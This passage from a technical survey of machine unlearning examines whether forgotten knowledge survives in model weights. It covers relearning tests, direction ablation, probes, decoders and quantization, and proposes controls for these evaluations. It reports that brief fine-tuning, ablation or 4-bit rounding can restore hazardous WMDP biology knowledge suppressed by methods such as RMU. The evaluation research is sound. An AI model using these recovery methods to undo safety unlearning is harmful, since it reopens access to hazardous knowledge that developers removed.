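Shared phrasing is unlikely to explain every recovery. Yoon and colleagues tested methods that act on the probabilities of output tokens, and TOFU's questions follow unusually rigid patterns. RMU scrambles activations instead, and fine-tuning on ten harmless texts was enough to reverse most of its effect on biology questions. Yoon and colleagues also found that when they paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, the names no longer returned once unlearning had run for 50 steps. But paraphrasing also reduced the forget set's similarity to the relearning set to 0.22, so this doesn't show that the names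 had left the weights. A relearning set as varied as the paraphrases would be a harder test.

Phrasing matters, which helps the independent-facts test. T and V share a format but no facts, so retraining on T restores the format without supplying the answers to V.

### The objection that the test itself teaches

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that fine-tuning can raise accuracy on a forget set even when there was no knowledge to recover. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed and so could not have learned about TOFU's invented authors. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, its accuracy on other questions from the same collection improved significantly. A researcher who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for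 recovered knowledge.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. If the correct option were usually the longest, for instance, a model could learn to choose the longest option without knowing anything about the author. The collection also has ten questions about each of 200 authors. Unless the researchers kept all questions about an author on the same side of the split, some fine-tuning questions may have helped the model answer the test questions.

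They also found that the outcome depends on the format of the data. They unlearned WMDP biology in one model with multiple-choice questions and in another with running text, then fine-tuned each on harmless data in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who doesn't know how a model was unlearned might choose the wrong format and underestimate how much knowledge remains.

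Even the way of scoring a multiple-choice question matters. The usual method compares the probabilities of the four letters. Another method omits the letters and chooses the option a with the highest value of

(1/|a|) · log P(a | question),

which is the average log-probability of the words in that option. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models mostly regained the original accuracy when Feng and colleagues compared letters. They did not regain it when the researchers compared the text of the options, and the difference was largest for NPO. Fine-tuning may have restored the model's ability to recognise the right option without restoring its ability to produce the answer.

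The first objection applies most directly to experiments that fine-tune a model on part of a benchmark, test it on the rest, and don't give the same training to a model without the knowledge. It doesn't apply to direction ablation, which involves no training. It is also weak against the recovery of birthdays after RMU, because a model that had never seen them scored only 31.2%. The results for book titles from Hu and colleagues and for authors' names from Yoon and colleagues hold up against the objections about teaching and letter scoring, because models without the knowledge recovered none of the titles or names, and the tested models had to write the answers out in full.

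The independent-facts results for pretrained knowledge are more likely to be affected by spurious cues, because they rely on letters and were not compared with results from a model that lacked the facts. Such cues could account for some of the recovered accuracy, although they would have to be very strong to produce a recovery rate of 88%.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose how much information a test adds and set a limit on it. That limit should apply to the information the fine-tuning data contain about the test answers, because the total number of bits can mislead. Each answer to a four-option question carries two bits, so the answers in the fine-tuning set T carry 1,256 bits and those in the test set V carry 314. If the facts are independent, none of the bits in T are about V, even though T has four times as many. Information about the test answers is harder to measure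 than total bits, but fine-tuning a model that lacks the knowledge on T and testing it on V gives a practical estimate.

These studies tested only a few unlearning methods, on academic benchmarks, and present their results as proof that existing evaluations are flawed. This doesn't mean any particular recovery was false.

### A higher score with little recovered knowledge

Hu and colleagues measured the same RMU version of Zephyr-7B on its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP and the quality of its free-text answers, again graded from 1 to 10.

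| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After RMU and fine-tuning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After RMU, with the corrupted layer set to zero before fine-tuning | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary fine-tuning closed 83% of the gap in multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the gap in answer quality. Most of the written answers were a single token repeated. The model still could not explain the material, although the multiple-choice score alone would have suggested that it could.

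The low answer quality didn't show that the knowledge was gone either. Setting the corrupted layer to zero before fine-tuning closed 73% of the gap in answer quality but only 45% of the gap in multiple-choice accuracy. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning reduced the scrambling enough for the model to answer multiple-choice questions, but writing about a hazardous subject triggered it again. This would fit RMU models' sensitivity to hazardous keywords.

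An informal forum report from 2026 found similar problems in six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each produced with a different method. The author first used direction ablation, which raised accuracy on the biology questions from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for a variant of it. The author then read samples of the models' text for questions whose answers had changed. The reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of the samples for RMU and 47% for the variant. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option, made no sense or gave no support for it.

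We should expect some unsupported answers even if the knowledge did return. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest from four options, an accuracy of 53.9% means it knows about 39% of the answers. More than a quarter of its correct answers are then lucky guesses.

Some of the bad reasoning also occurred because the models were generally impaired. For questions that the RMU model had answered correctly both before and after ablation, the text supported the answer in only 63% of samples and was contradictory or incoherent in 37%, compared with about 7% for the original Llama model. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 30 answers each, so the difference between 40% and 63% is only suggestive.

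The author also fine-tuned the six models on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems that has nothing to do with biology. These are the results for RMU and gradient difference:

| Method | Biology accuracy, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

Fine-tuning returned the RMU model's biology accuracy almost to the original model's 73.2%, while its general knowledge declined slightly. Math word problems can't teach that much biology, so the knowledge had probably survived. The gradient-difference model scored at chance on MMLU before fine-tuning, so unlearning had damaged it far beyond biology. Fine-tuning then raised its MMLU score by 29.8 points and its biology score by 27.7. Its biology knowledge had probably survived too, since word problems are an unlikely source.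 But the result is weak evidence about whether unlearning had targeted biology in particular, because a general repair would raise both scores.

### Controls for a relearning test

Each failure in these experiments suggests a control:

| What could explain the result | Control |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuning data contain the answers or clues to them | Give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge |
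| Fine-tuning improves the handling of the question format | Give the same fine-tuning to the original model |
| Fine-tuning repairs general damage | Measure unrelated abilities before and after |
| The model can choose a letter but can't give the answer | Score free-text answers too |
| One relearning text gets more training, or the measurement misses the peak | Use equal numbers of training steps and report the whole curve |
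| The test is too weak to find hidden knowledge | Try it on a model in which the knowledge is known to be hidden |

The comparison with a model that lacks the knowledge can also improve the recovery rate. Write a_u, a_o and a_n for the accuracies of the unlearned model, the original model and the model without the knowledge, all after the same fine-tuning. The share of the knowledge that the test recovered is then

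(a_u − a_n) / (a_o − a_n).

In the earlier example, a_u was 66% and a_o was 75%. If the model without the knowledge scores 31%, the recovered share is 35/44, or 80%. If it scores 60%, because the fine-tuning questions reveal a lot about the test questions, the share is 6/15, or 40%. The recovery rate Deeb and Roger use would be 88% in both cases.

Researchers can easily obtain a model that lacks knowledge of invented authors and birthdays, but usually not one that lacks a fact from pretraining. For pretraining facts, they could add questions in the same style about things they have made up. No model could have learned the answers, so any accuracy above chance on these questions would show how much fine-tuning improves scores through format and spurious cues. This check would not detect gains from real clues about the forgotten subject, such as general biology that helps with a specialised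 question.

Researchers also need to choose the fine-tuning text carefully if they want to interpret a failure to recover knowledge. Fine-tuning the gradient-ascent model on gibberish left it at chance on WMDP, while fine-tuning it on relevant text raised its accuracy by more than 20 points. Someone who had tried only gibberish might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

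## Stronger inspections and the comparison with a retrained model

The result of a relearning test depends on the fine-tuning text, and each new text requires another training run. Several groups have therefore looked for better evidence in the unlearned model itself. They measure how far its activations have moved, train decoders to write out answers, or estimate how much information the old and new activations share. All these measurements need a baseline beyond the original model and random guessing.

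### How far the activations moved

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ran the same texts through language models before and after unlearning and compared the activations at every layer. Two of their measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the direction of greatest variation before unlearning and the one after. It is 1 if the direction stayed the same and 0 if the two are at right angles.

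PCA shift follows the average activation in the plane of the original model's first two directions. If the average at layer i moved by Δ₁(i) along the first and Δ₂(i) along the second, the mean PCA distance over L layers is

(1/L) Σ_i √(Δ₁(i)² + Δ₂(i)²).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models arrange the inputs relative to one another. Let the rows of X be the original model's activations for a set of inputs and the rows of Y the unlearned model's, each with the average subtracted. The matrix K_X = XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows in X, and K_Y = YYᵀ does the same for Y. Then

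CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / √(Tr(K_X²) · Tr(K_Y²)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements match, even if one is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Fisher information describes the weights. For a weight w_i it is

F_i = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i)²],

which is large if a small change to the weight would strongly affect the probability of the correct output y.

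None of these formulas measures facts or answers, so a large change in activations is not evidence that knowledge was removed. If a layer adds the same long vector to every activation, the PCA distance can be very large, but subtracting the vector restores the original activations. RMU does roughly this on hazardous text, and direction ablation brought the biology score back.

Such a shift doesn't affect CKA, which subtracts the averages, but CKA can miss a real deletion. For example, activations might have two uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 100 that carries the topic and one with variance 1 that carries the answer. Setting the second coordinate to zero deletes the answer completely, yet CKA only falls to 100/√10,001, or 0.99995.

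Fisher information can be zero for the weights that store a fact. In the hypothetical network where noise stops a neuron from retrieving "1948", the weights that would write the year into the residual stream are multiplied by the neuron's output, which is zero. Changing these weights slightly doesn't affect the network's answer, so their Fisher information on that question is zero, although they still encode the year.

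### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues combined these measures with relearning and sorted unlearning into four regimes. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning restores almost all the performance on the forget set. The table shows an example of each regime from Yi-6B, a language model subjected to a series of requests to unlearn research abstracts and computer code. It gives the accuracy of the original, unlearned and relearned models.

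| Regime | Unlearning | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | The same, with much larger training steps | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | NPO, 6 requests | 78.9% → 71.6% → 71.2% | 65.5% → 59.4% → 59.4% |
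| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient difference on the most influential weights, 50 requests | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |

Both gradient-ascent runs ruined the model's accuracy, but the mean PCA distance on forget-set text was 11.5 in the reversible run and 133.2 in the irreversible one. Xu and colleagues conclude that this distance helps to predict whether relearning will work. It does in this comparison, but the irreversible run also destroyed the model's other abilities, so it provides little evidence about removing selected knowledge.

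In the last regime, the one developers want, the mean PCA distance was 11.8, almost the same as in the fully reversible run. The reversible run used the forget set itself for relearning, while the last run used half of the retain set. In the main experiments, even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The last run may therefore have been a weaker test of whether the forgetting could be reversed, and Xu and colleagues call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

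"Reversible" is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning on the forget set can teach the material again. Some relearned models scored 83.8% on the forget set, five points above the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may strengthen useful features, but a simpler explanation is that the models were trained again on the material they were tested on.

Word problems provide better evidence of suppression, because the forget set could hardly have taught the model to solve them. In the reversible gradient-ascent run, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 39.6% to 0%, then returned to 39.9% after relearning on abstracts and code. The model had almost certainly kept the ability to solve word problems when its accuracy fell, but this doesn't show that it had also kept its knowledge of the abstracts.

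The NPO example shows that the categories are loose. Xu and colleagues classify it as reversible, although relearning left accuracy on the forget set slightly lower than before. They acknowledge that precise thresholds between the regimes are hard to define.

### Decoders that write out the answer

A decoder can identify the year that an activation encodes, which a similarity measure can't do. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer of the unlearned models. Each decoder is a linear map like the model's output layer and is initialized with that layer's weights. Unlike the logit lens, it can adapt to an intermediate layer that stores information in a different format.

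The decoder also has to produce the answer in words. It predicts a token, the model processes that token along with the question, and the decoder predicts the next one from the new activations. This is harder than choosing among four letters, even though the decoder is linear.

The researchers tested the decoders on three benchmarks. For TOFU, a language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. MUSE-News tests whether a model can continue news articles word for word and answer factual questions about them. For WMDP, the researchers removed the answer options from the biology questions, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 4.

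On TOFU, for almost every method, decoders for the hidden layers recovered more than appeared in the output. On MUSE-News, NPO lowered the output score for reproducing articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but decoders still recovered considerable article text from several layers. On WMDP, three methods had output scores close to zero, but decoders recovered substantial content.

The WMDP result for RMU was more surprising. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2% compared with 42.5% for NPO, but decoders recovered much more from its activations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RMU's scrambling stops the model from computing the answer, because a decoder can't read an answer the model hasn't computed. Perhaps the scrambling is incomplete, as the RMU model's better-than-chance letter answers had suggested. Or the decoder may have supplied some of the content itself, since it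 was trained on most of the other answers and the grading gives credit for partly correct text.

To check that each decoder was reading knowledge from the model rather than learning it in training, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained it on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the remaining 20%. This prevents the decoder from memorising the test answers. But as in relearning tests, training questions about an author can give clues to the answers to test questions about the same author, and the paper does not describe a split by author. A random split of TOFU's 400 questions would leave about 16 training questions per author.

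The decoders are large enough to learn from such clues. A decoder for the Llama model used on TOFU has more than 260 million weights. The comparison with the model's output is also unequal, because only the decoder is trained on the 320 answers.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report no decoder scores for a reference model never trained on the authors, so the difference between decoder and output scores doesn't show how much knowledge survived. Comparing unlearning methods with each other is more informative because each is tested with the same questions and the same kind of decoder.

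A further experiment offers some evidence that the decoders read information still present in the model's activations. The researchers developed PARS, an unlearning method that penalises a model when trained decoders can still produce the forget-set text from its activations. If the decoders had learned everything from their own training, PARS should not make relearning harder. On MUSE-News, brief fine-tuning raised the score for reproducing articles to 41.5 after NPO but only to 26.8 after PARS. But on TOFU, both methods scored 20.4 after relearning. The paper also claims a 61% improvement in the MUSE-News score over SAM, an earlier defence against relearning, but its own figures, 41.3 for SAM and 26.8 for PARS, give an improvement of 35%.

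### Information shared by the old and new activations

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure how much information unlearning leaves behind. They write B for the original model's activation on a text, U for the unlearned model's, and Y for a label that records whether the text belongs to the forget set. They then split the information that B and U together contain about Y into four parts:

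I(Y; B, U) = I_B + I_U + I_shared + I_joint.

I_B, which Goel and colleagues call unlearned knowledge, is information about Y that only the original activation contains. I_shared, which they call residual knowledge, is information that either activation provides on its own. I_U is information that only the unlearned activation contains, and I_joint is information that requires both. Since I(Y; B) = I_B + I_shared, any information about Y that the original activation contained is either unlearned or residual.

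To estimate the residual part, they train two logistic probes to predict Y, one from B and one from U, and push the probes to give the same predictions. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and L the average loss of the two agreeing probes, the estimate is

I_shared = H(Y) − L.

When the two labels are equally common, H(Y) is one bit, so if the agreeing probes have an average loss of 0.3 bits, the residual knowledge is 0.7 bits. Goel and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because more powerful probes might find more. The estimate of unlearned knowledge is correspondingly too high, because it includes information that has only moved into a nonlinear form.

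On TOFU and MUSE, linear probes could still identify forget-set texts after unlearning with each of the main methods. Goel and colleagues also report that the residual knowledge score correlates strongly with the success of known attacks that reconstruct forgotten data. The score can therefore help estimate risk, and they propose using it to decide when a model should decline to answer.

But Y records which texts belong to the forget set, not what the model knows about them. TOFU questions contain the authors' names, so a probe could learn to recognise the 20 forgotten names in the activations of any model that represents names distinctly, including one that had never encountered these authors. The original model and a retrained reference model would then share residual knowledge, even though the reference was never trained on the forget set. Goel and colleagues suggest that residual knowledge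 near zero could certify unlearning, but a perfectly retrained model might fail that test.

### Why a retrained model scores 45%

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain repeatedly. They tried to make a network forget the 5,000 airplane photos in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. For reference, they trained ten networks on the other nine classes and kept an eleventh aside as a check.

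Five of the seven unlearning methods reduced accuracy on airplanes to about 0% and kept accuracy on the other classes above 96%. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognise all ten classes, including airplanes. They also measured how closely the networks' airplane activations matched those of retrained networks, and fine-tuned some of the networks on five airplane photographs until they recognised at least 90% of new airplanes.

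| Network | Output accuracy on airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes | CKA with retrained networks | Fine-tuning passes to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.580 | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0% | 70.2% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
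| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.087 | Not reached (0 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 0.627 | – |

The probe reached 45.1% on a network that had never trained on an airplane from CIFAR-10, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The probe learned from labelled airplanes, so it only needed the network to have features that set airplanes apart. Training on birds, ships and trucks produces many such features. The networks had also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, which gave them general visual features from the beginning. None of these features came from the deleted photographs, so 45.1% is the baseline for a network that retains nothing from them.

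How much SCRUB appears to have kept depends on the baseline. Compared with guessing, it seems to have kept (46.0 − 10)/(98.2 − 10), or 41%, of what a probe could read from the original network. Compared with retraining, it kept (46.0 − 45.1)/(98.2 − 45.1), or less than 2%, while POUR-P still kept 72%. Yong and colleagues give only one probe score for retraining, so SCRUB's 0.9-point difference from it may be due to chance, but POUR-P's 38-point difference is much harder to explain that way.

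In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes could recover nearly the original accuracy after many leading unlearning methods. They attribute the methods' apparent success to a mismatch between the last hidden layer and the classifier that takes it as input. They also show that changing only the classifier can bring accuracy on a forgotten class close to zero without reducing accuracy on the others. Their analysis assumes that the original network has reached neural collapse, a state in which the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average. The classifier can then stop assigning the forgotten label while that class's cluster stays where it was.

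Tight clusters may also explain why POUR-P had the highest probe score. POUR-P edits the last hidden layer with a projection. If this moves the airplane cluster to the centre of the other nine, those nine can be arranged much as they are in a retrained network, but the airplanes stay bunched together. A linear probe can then pick them out by giving the airplane label a score of 0.5 everywhere and every other label a score of 1 at its own cluster and 0 at the centre, so that the airplane label has the highest score only at the centre. In a retrained network, airplanes would probably be scattered among birds, ships and other classes, where they are harder to separate.

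Relearning results also need to be compared with those of a retrained model. Seven of the ten retrained networks passed the 90% mark after seeing five airplanes, although they had no airplane knowledge to recover. Their accuracy on the other classes fell to between 36% and 58%. SSD and POUR-D reached the mark sooner and kept 77% to 83% accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that they had retained something useful. SCRUB was fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to 0%, probably because it had learned to call every picture an airplane.

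The inspections often disagree. SCRUB was almost perfect when judged by the probe, but CKA showed that its activations for airplanes were less similar to the retrained model's than the original network's were. After Amnesiac, a probe could still recognise airplanes easily, yet fine-tuning did not recover the class within the number of passes tested. CKA was least informative in early layers, where even the original network scored about 0.9.

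Yong and colleagues used their ten retrained networks to estimate how much CKA varies between valid retraining runs, and obtained a range of 0.777 to 0.836 for airplanes. The network they had kept aside scored within this range, and every unlearned network scored outside it. They conclude from a score outside the range that unlearning did not reproduce retraining, but they do not treat a score inside it as proof of forgetting. When a score falls outside the range, the test also cannot determine whether the difference consists of airplane knowledge or other damage.

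Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether an example was in the training data, can also score too low. The attack scored 81.1% on the original network and 26.3% on the retrained one, but only 4.2% on the Amnesiac network and 4.9% on the SSD network. The Amnesiac and SSD networks therefore behave unlike one that never saw the photographs, although researchers usually count lower scores as better.

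This affects how we should read the near-chance probe results on WMDP. A retrained language model might well score above chance there, so the results may mean that RMU had disrupted the model's processing of the whole subject.

### Features that retraining selects

When two networks give the same outputs from different activations, the difference may not matter while nobody trains them further. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show that a single training step can expose it. Let φ(x) be the last hidden activation and Wᵀφ(x) the output. If a gradient step of size η on example i updates only W, the output for example j changes by

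−η (φ(x_i) · φ(x_j)) g_i,

where g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example i. An unlearned and a retrained network with identical outputs have the same g_i. After the step, their outputs differ wherever their inner products φ(x_i) · φ(x_j) differ. CKA compares the same inner products after centring, so a mismatch there means that the two networks will respond differently to further training.

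Matching a retrained network may also require features that the original never had. In an example based on the one Dolgova and colleagues analyse, every input contains a shortcut that always reveals the label y, which is −1 or +1. It also contains two numbers whose product is 0.01y in 99% of the examples and −0.99y in the other 1%. Over all the data, the average agreement between product and label is

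0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0,

so the network learns only the shortcut. Once the 1% is deleted, the product always has the same sign as the label. Dolgova and colleagues prove that their simplified network, retrained on the remaining data, comes to rely on the product, while the shortcut's relative strength shrinks towards zero.

Unlearning by training on random labels doesn't reproduce this switch. In this example it leaves the shortcut 49.5 times as strong as the product. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining from scratch.

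The example also shows why a mismatch with retraining doesn't prove that deleted information remains. An unlearned network could keep no trace of the deleted 1% and still differ from the retrained one because it never learned to use the product.

In an experiment with real images, Dolgova and colleagues deleted 20% of the CIFAR-100 training data and applied eight unlearning methods. They then trained a new output layer on each frozen network to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3%, and the unlearned ones scored between 75.5% and 89.7%. Networks that lacked more of the retrained network's features generally did worse.

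However, a network that has forgotten nothing can also have a small mismatch on flower photographs. The original network, before any unlearning, had a feature discrepancy of 0.049, slightly below the best unlearning method's 0.050. The researchers therefore also compared features on the deleted data, where networks with a larger mismatch differed more from retrained ones after partial relearning. Restoring missing features and removing extra ones generally made the networks behave more like retrained ones, which suggests that the mismatch was at least partly responsible for the difference.

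## Why knowledge can survive in the weights

Nobody can read facts directly from a language model's weights, but researchers can read them from the weights of a very small network. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses such networks to observe what unlearning does to a piece of knowledge.

### A network with readable weights

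They trained two-layer networks to decide whether a logical formula is true. One formula begins

(x₆ ∧ x₁₅ ∧ x₁₁ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₀ ∧ x₇) ∨ …,

where each x is true or false, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula is true if every variable in at least one bracket is true. Each bracket, or clause, stands for one concept. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. Some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause and raise the output when the whole clause is true. Other neurons lower the output when scattered variables are true but no clause is complete.

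The researchers made the networks forget clauses in three ways. Gradient ascent trained a network to do worse on the target clause. The task-vector method fine-tuned a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trained a network from random weights to imitate the original on data without the target clause. The researchers chose settings at which the network no longer detected the target clause but still recognised the others. They then fine-tuned this network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it again recognised 80% of the target clause's examples.

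The table gives results for formulas whose clauses share no variables. Cosine distance compares the weights that encoded the clause before and after erasure. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and about 1 if they are unrelated. The two figures are for neurons that raise the output and neurons that lower it.

| Erasure method | Cosine distance | Median recovery on the target clause | Recovery on other clauses only |
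|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 and 0.002 | 7 epochs | 46% of runs, median 37 epochs |
| Task vector | 0.004 and 0.017 | 10 epochs | 83% of runs, median 14 epochs |
| Distillation | 1.013 and 0.989 | 17 epochs | No runs |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer detected the clause, but the weights that encoded it had hardly changed direction. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on each of a clause's four variables and fires when their sum exceeds 3.5. A complete clause gives 4, so the neuron fires. If unlearning lowers each weight to 0.85, the sum is 3.4 and it doesn't fire. Someone could still identify the clause from the weights, and raising each one by 0.03 would make the neuron fire again. The cosine distance between the old and new weights is exactly 0, because it compares their direction and ignores their overall size. But the weights that Kodama and colleagues plot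 also look very similar before and after gradient ascent.

The distilled networks are a control because they started from random weights and never trained on the target clause. Fine-tuning them on other clauses never produced it, so when the clause returned in networks that had undergone gradient ascent, it must have come from their weights. Fine-tuning on the target clause itself is less informative because even the distilled networks learned it in 17 epochs, only about two and a half times as many as the networks that still encoded it needed.

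Fine-tuning on other clauses restored the target clause more often in formulas whose clauses shared variables. In those formulas, it restored the clause in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in 6% after distillation.

### Retracing the erasure

Training on other clauses might restore a forgotten one by accident, if the erasure was so slight that any small disturbance could undo it. Or it might pull the weights back towards their original values, because the clauses partly rely on the same features. To distinguish these explanations, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight change between the original and the erased network, d₀, with the change during fine-tuning, d_f. They did this for each neuron and clause, and split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part at right angles to it. The parallel fraction is

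‖d_f,parallel‖ / ‖d_f‖.

Suppose erasure lowered four weights by 0.15 each. The fraction is 1 if fine-tuning then raises each weight by 0.03, and 0 if it raises two and lowers the other two by 0.03. For a change in a random direction, the fraction would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight.

After task-vector erasure, the average fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every type of neuron, clause and fine-tuning data. After gradient ascent, it was between 0.71 and 1.00. Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding. The high values support this conclusion, since random drift is a poor explanation for them.

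However, the measure doesn't fully establish that the weights returned to their old values. It ignores sign, so weights that moved further from their original values would also score 1. When a clause reappeared, that showed its weights had moved back, but more than half of the gradient-ascent runs on other clauses didn't recover the clause. The variables within a clause also play equal roles, so almost any systematic training will change their weights by similar amounts. That alone may make d₀ and d_f point in nearly the same direction. It would also explain why clauses that nobody had tried to erase scored at least 0.91 after task-vector erasure.

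These networks have two layers, and each of their concepts is a sharply defined list of variables. Language models spread knowledge over many layers and can infer some facts from others. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Their experiment shows that a standard unlearning method can remove a behaviour while leaving its encoding almost untouched. To find out whether this happens in a language model, researchers need to run experiments that replace or alter parts of the model.

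### Stored vectors and their coefficients

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, carried out such an experiment. They started from a common view of a transformer's feed-forward sublayer as a memory. For an incoming activation x, the sublayer adds

M = Σ_i m_i v_i, with m = f(W_K x),

to the residual stream. The matrix W_K detects patterns in x, and f is a nonlinear function. The value vectors v_i are fixed weights that, on this view, contain the stored knowledge. Each coefficient m_i determines how much of v_i the sublayer adds for the current input. Unlearning could damage the value vectors, or it could leave them alone and change the coefficients.

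The researchers used two unlearning methods, DPO and gradient difference, on ten well-known concepts in each of two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA 2 and OLMo. They then restored one type of component at a time to its original state, in five consecutive layers. Their recovery score is

1 − (difference between repaired and original outputs) / (difference between unlearned and original outputs),

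where a difference is the mean squared difference in logits over the next 30 tokens.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the coefficients in the last few layers brought the score to 0.8 or more, and also restoring the attention sublayers' outputs raised it above 0.9.

The result for value vectors does not show on its own that the vectors still work. If unlearning had reduced a coefficient to zero, restoring its value vector would change nothing, even if unlearning had badly damaged that vector. But combining the original coefficients with the unlearned model's own value vectors produced output close to the original, so those vectors must still work.

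But the coefficients came from the original model while it processed the same question. By the last few layers, that model has probably computed most of its answer, so the transplanted coefficients may contain the answer. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether the unlearned model could still find the answer by itself. The score also compares all logits, not just those for correct answers, so 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the facts returned.

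Late coefficients affect every answer a model gives. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that, as unlearning continued, the models' answers to unrelated questions changed along with their answers about the target concepts.

### Divergence in late layers

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) also found that unlearning changed activations mainly in the late layers. They translated the TOFU benchmark into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught models all 200 of its invented authors, then used DPO to make the models answer that they didn't know about two of them. For the same question, activations before and after unlearning stayed similar through the early and middle layers.

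Xiang and colleagues caution that similar activations don't prove that a model is retrieving the same facts. Their PCA plots also give mixed evidence. For Chinese questions, the activations of the fine-tuned and unlearned models formed separate groups as early as layer 10. The unlearned model's activations also differed from those of a model that had never learned about the authors, even in the earliest layers.

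An intervention gave more direct evidence that the facts had survived. The researchers took another copy of the fine-tuned model and made it forget different authors. At each layer, they computed the average difference between this copy's activations and the fine-tuned model's, and used it as a direction. Subtracting these directions from the first unlearned model's activations restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Random directions restored much less.

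The directions came from questions about other authors, so they couldn't supply the missing answers. Directions computed from English questions also restored some answers in the other languages, which suggests that unlearning had added a fairly general signal for withholding answers. The percentages are best cases, because the researchers tuned the intervention's strength on the forgotten questions. The models had learned these facts through fine-tuning, and facts learned in pretraining may behave differently.

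DPO and gradient difference can produce late divergence because they only have to change a model's output tokens, and changing the layers near the output is enough to do that. RMU edits early layers, so late divergence doesn't occur with every unlearning method.

### Small changes that rounding can undo

People often quantise a language model before running it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can bring back knowledge that seemed to have been unlearned. They tested models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. For unlearning methods that also protected performance on a retain set (data the model should still handle well), the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before rounding and 83% after rounding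 to 4 bits per weight.

The table shows how closely the models reproduced the text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, outputs on the retain set held close to the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
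| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

At full precision, the first gradient-ascent model scored almost the same as the retrained reference model. Rounding to 4 bits raised the gradient-ascent model's score by more than 60 points and slightly lowered the reference model's.

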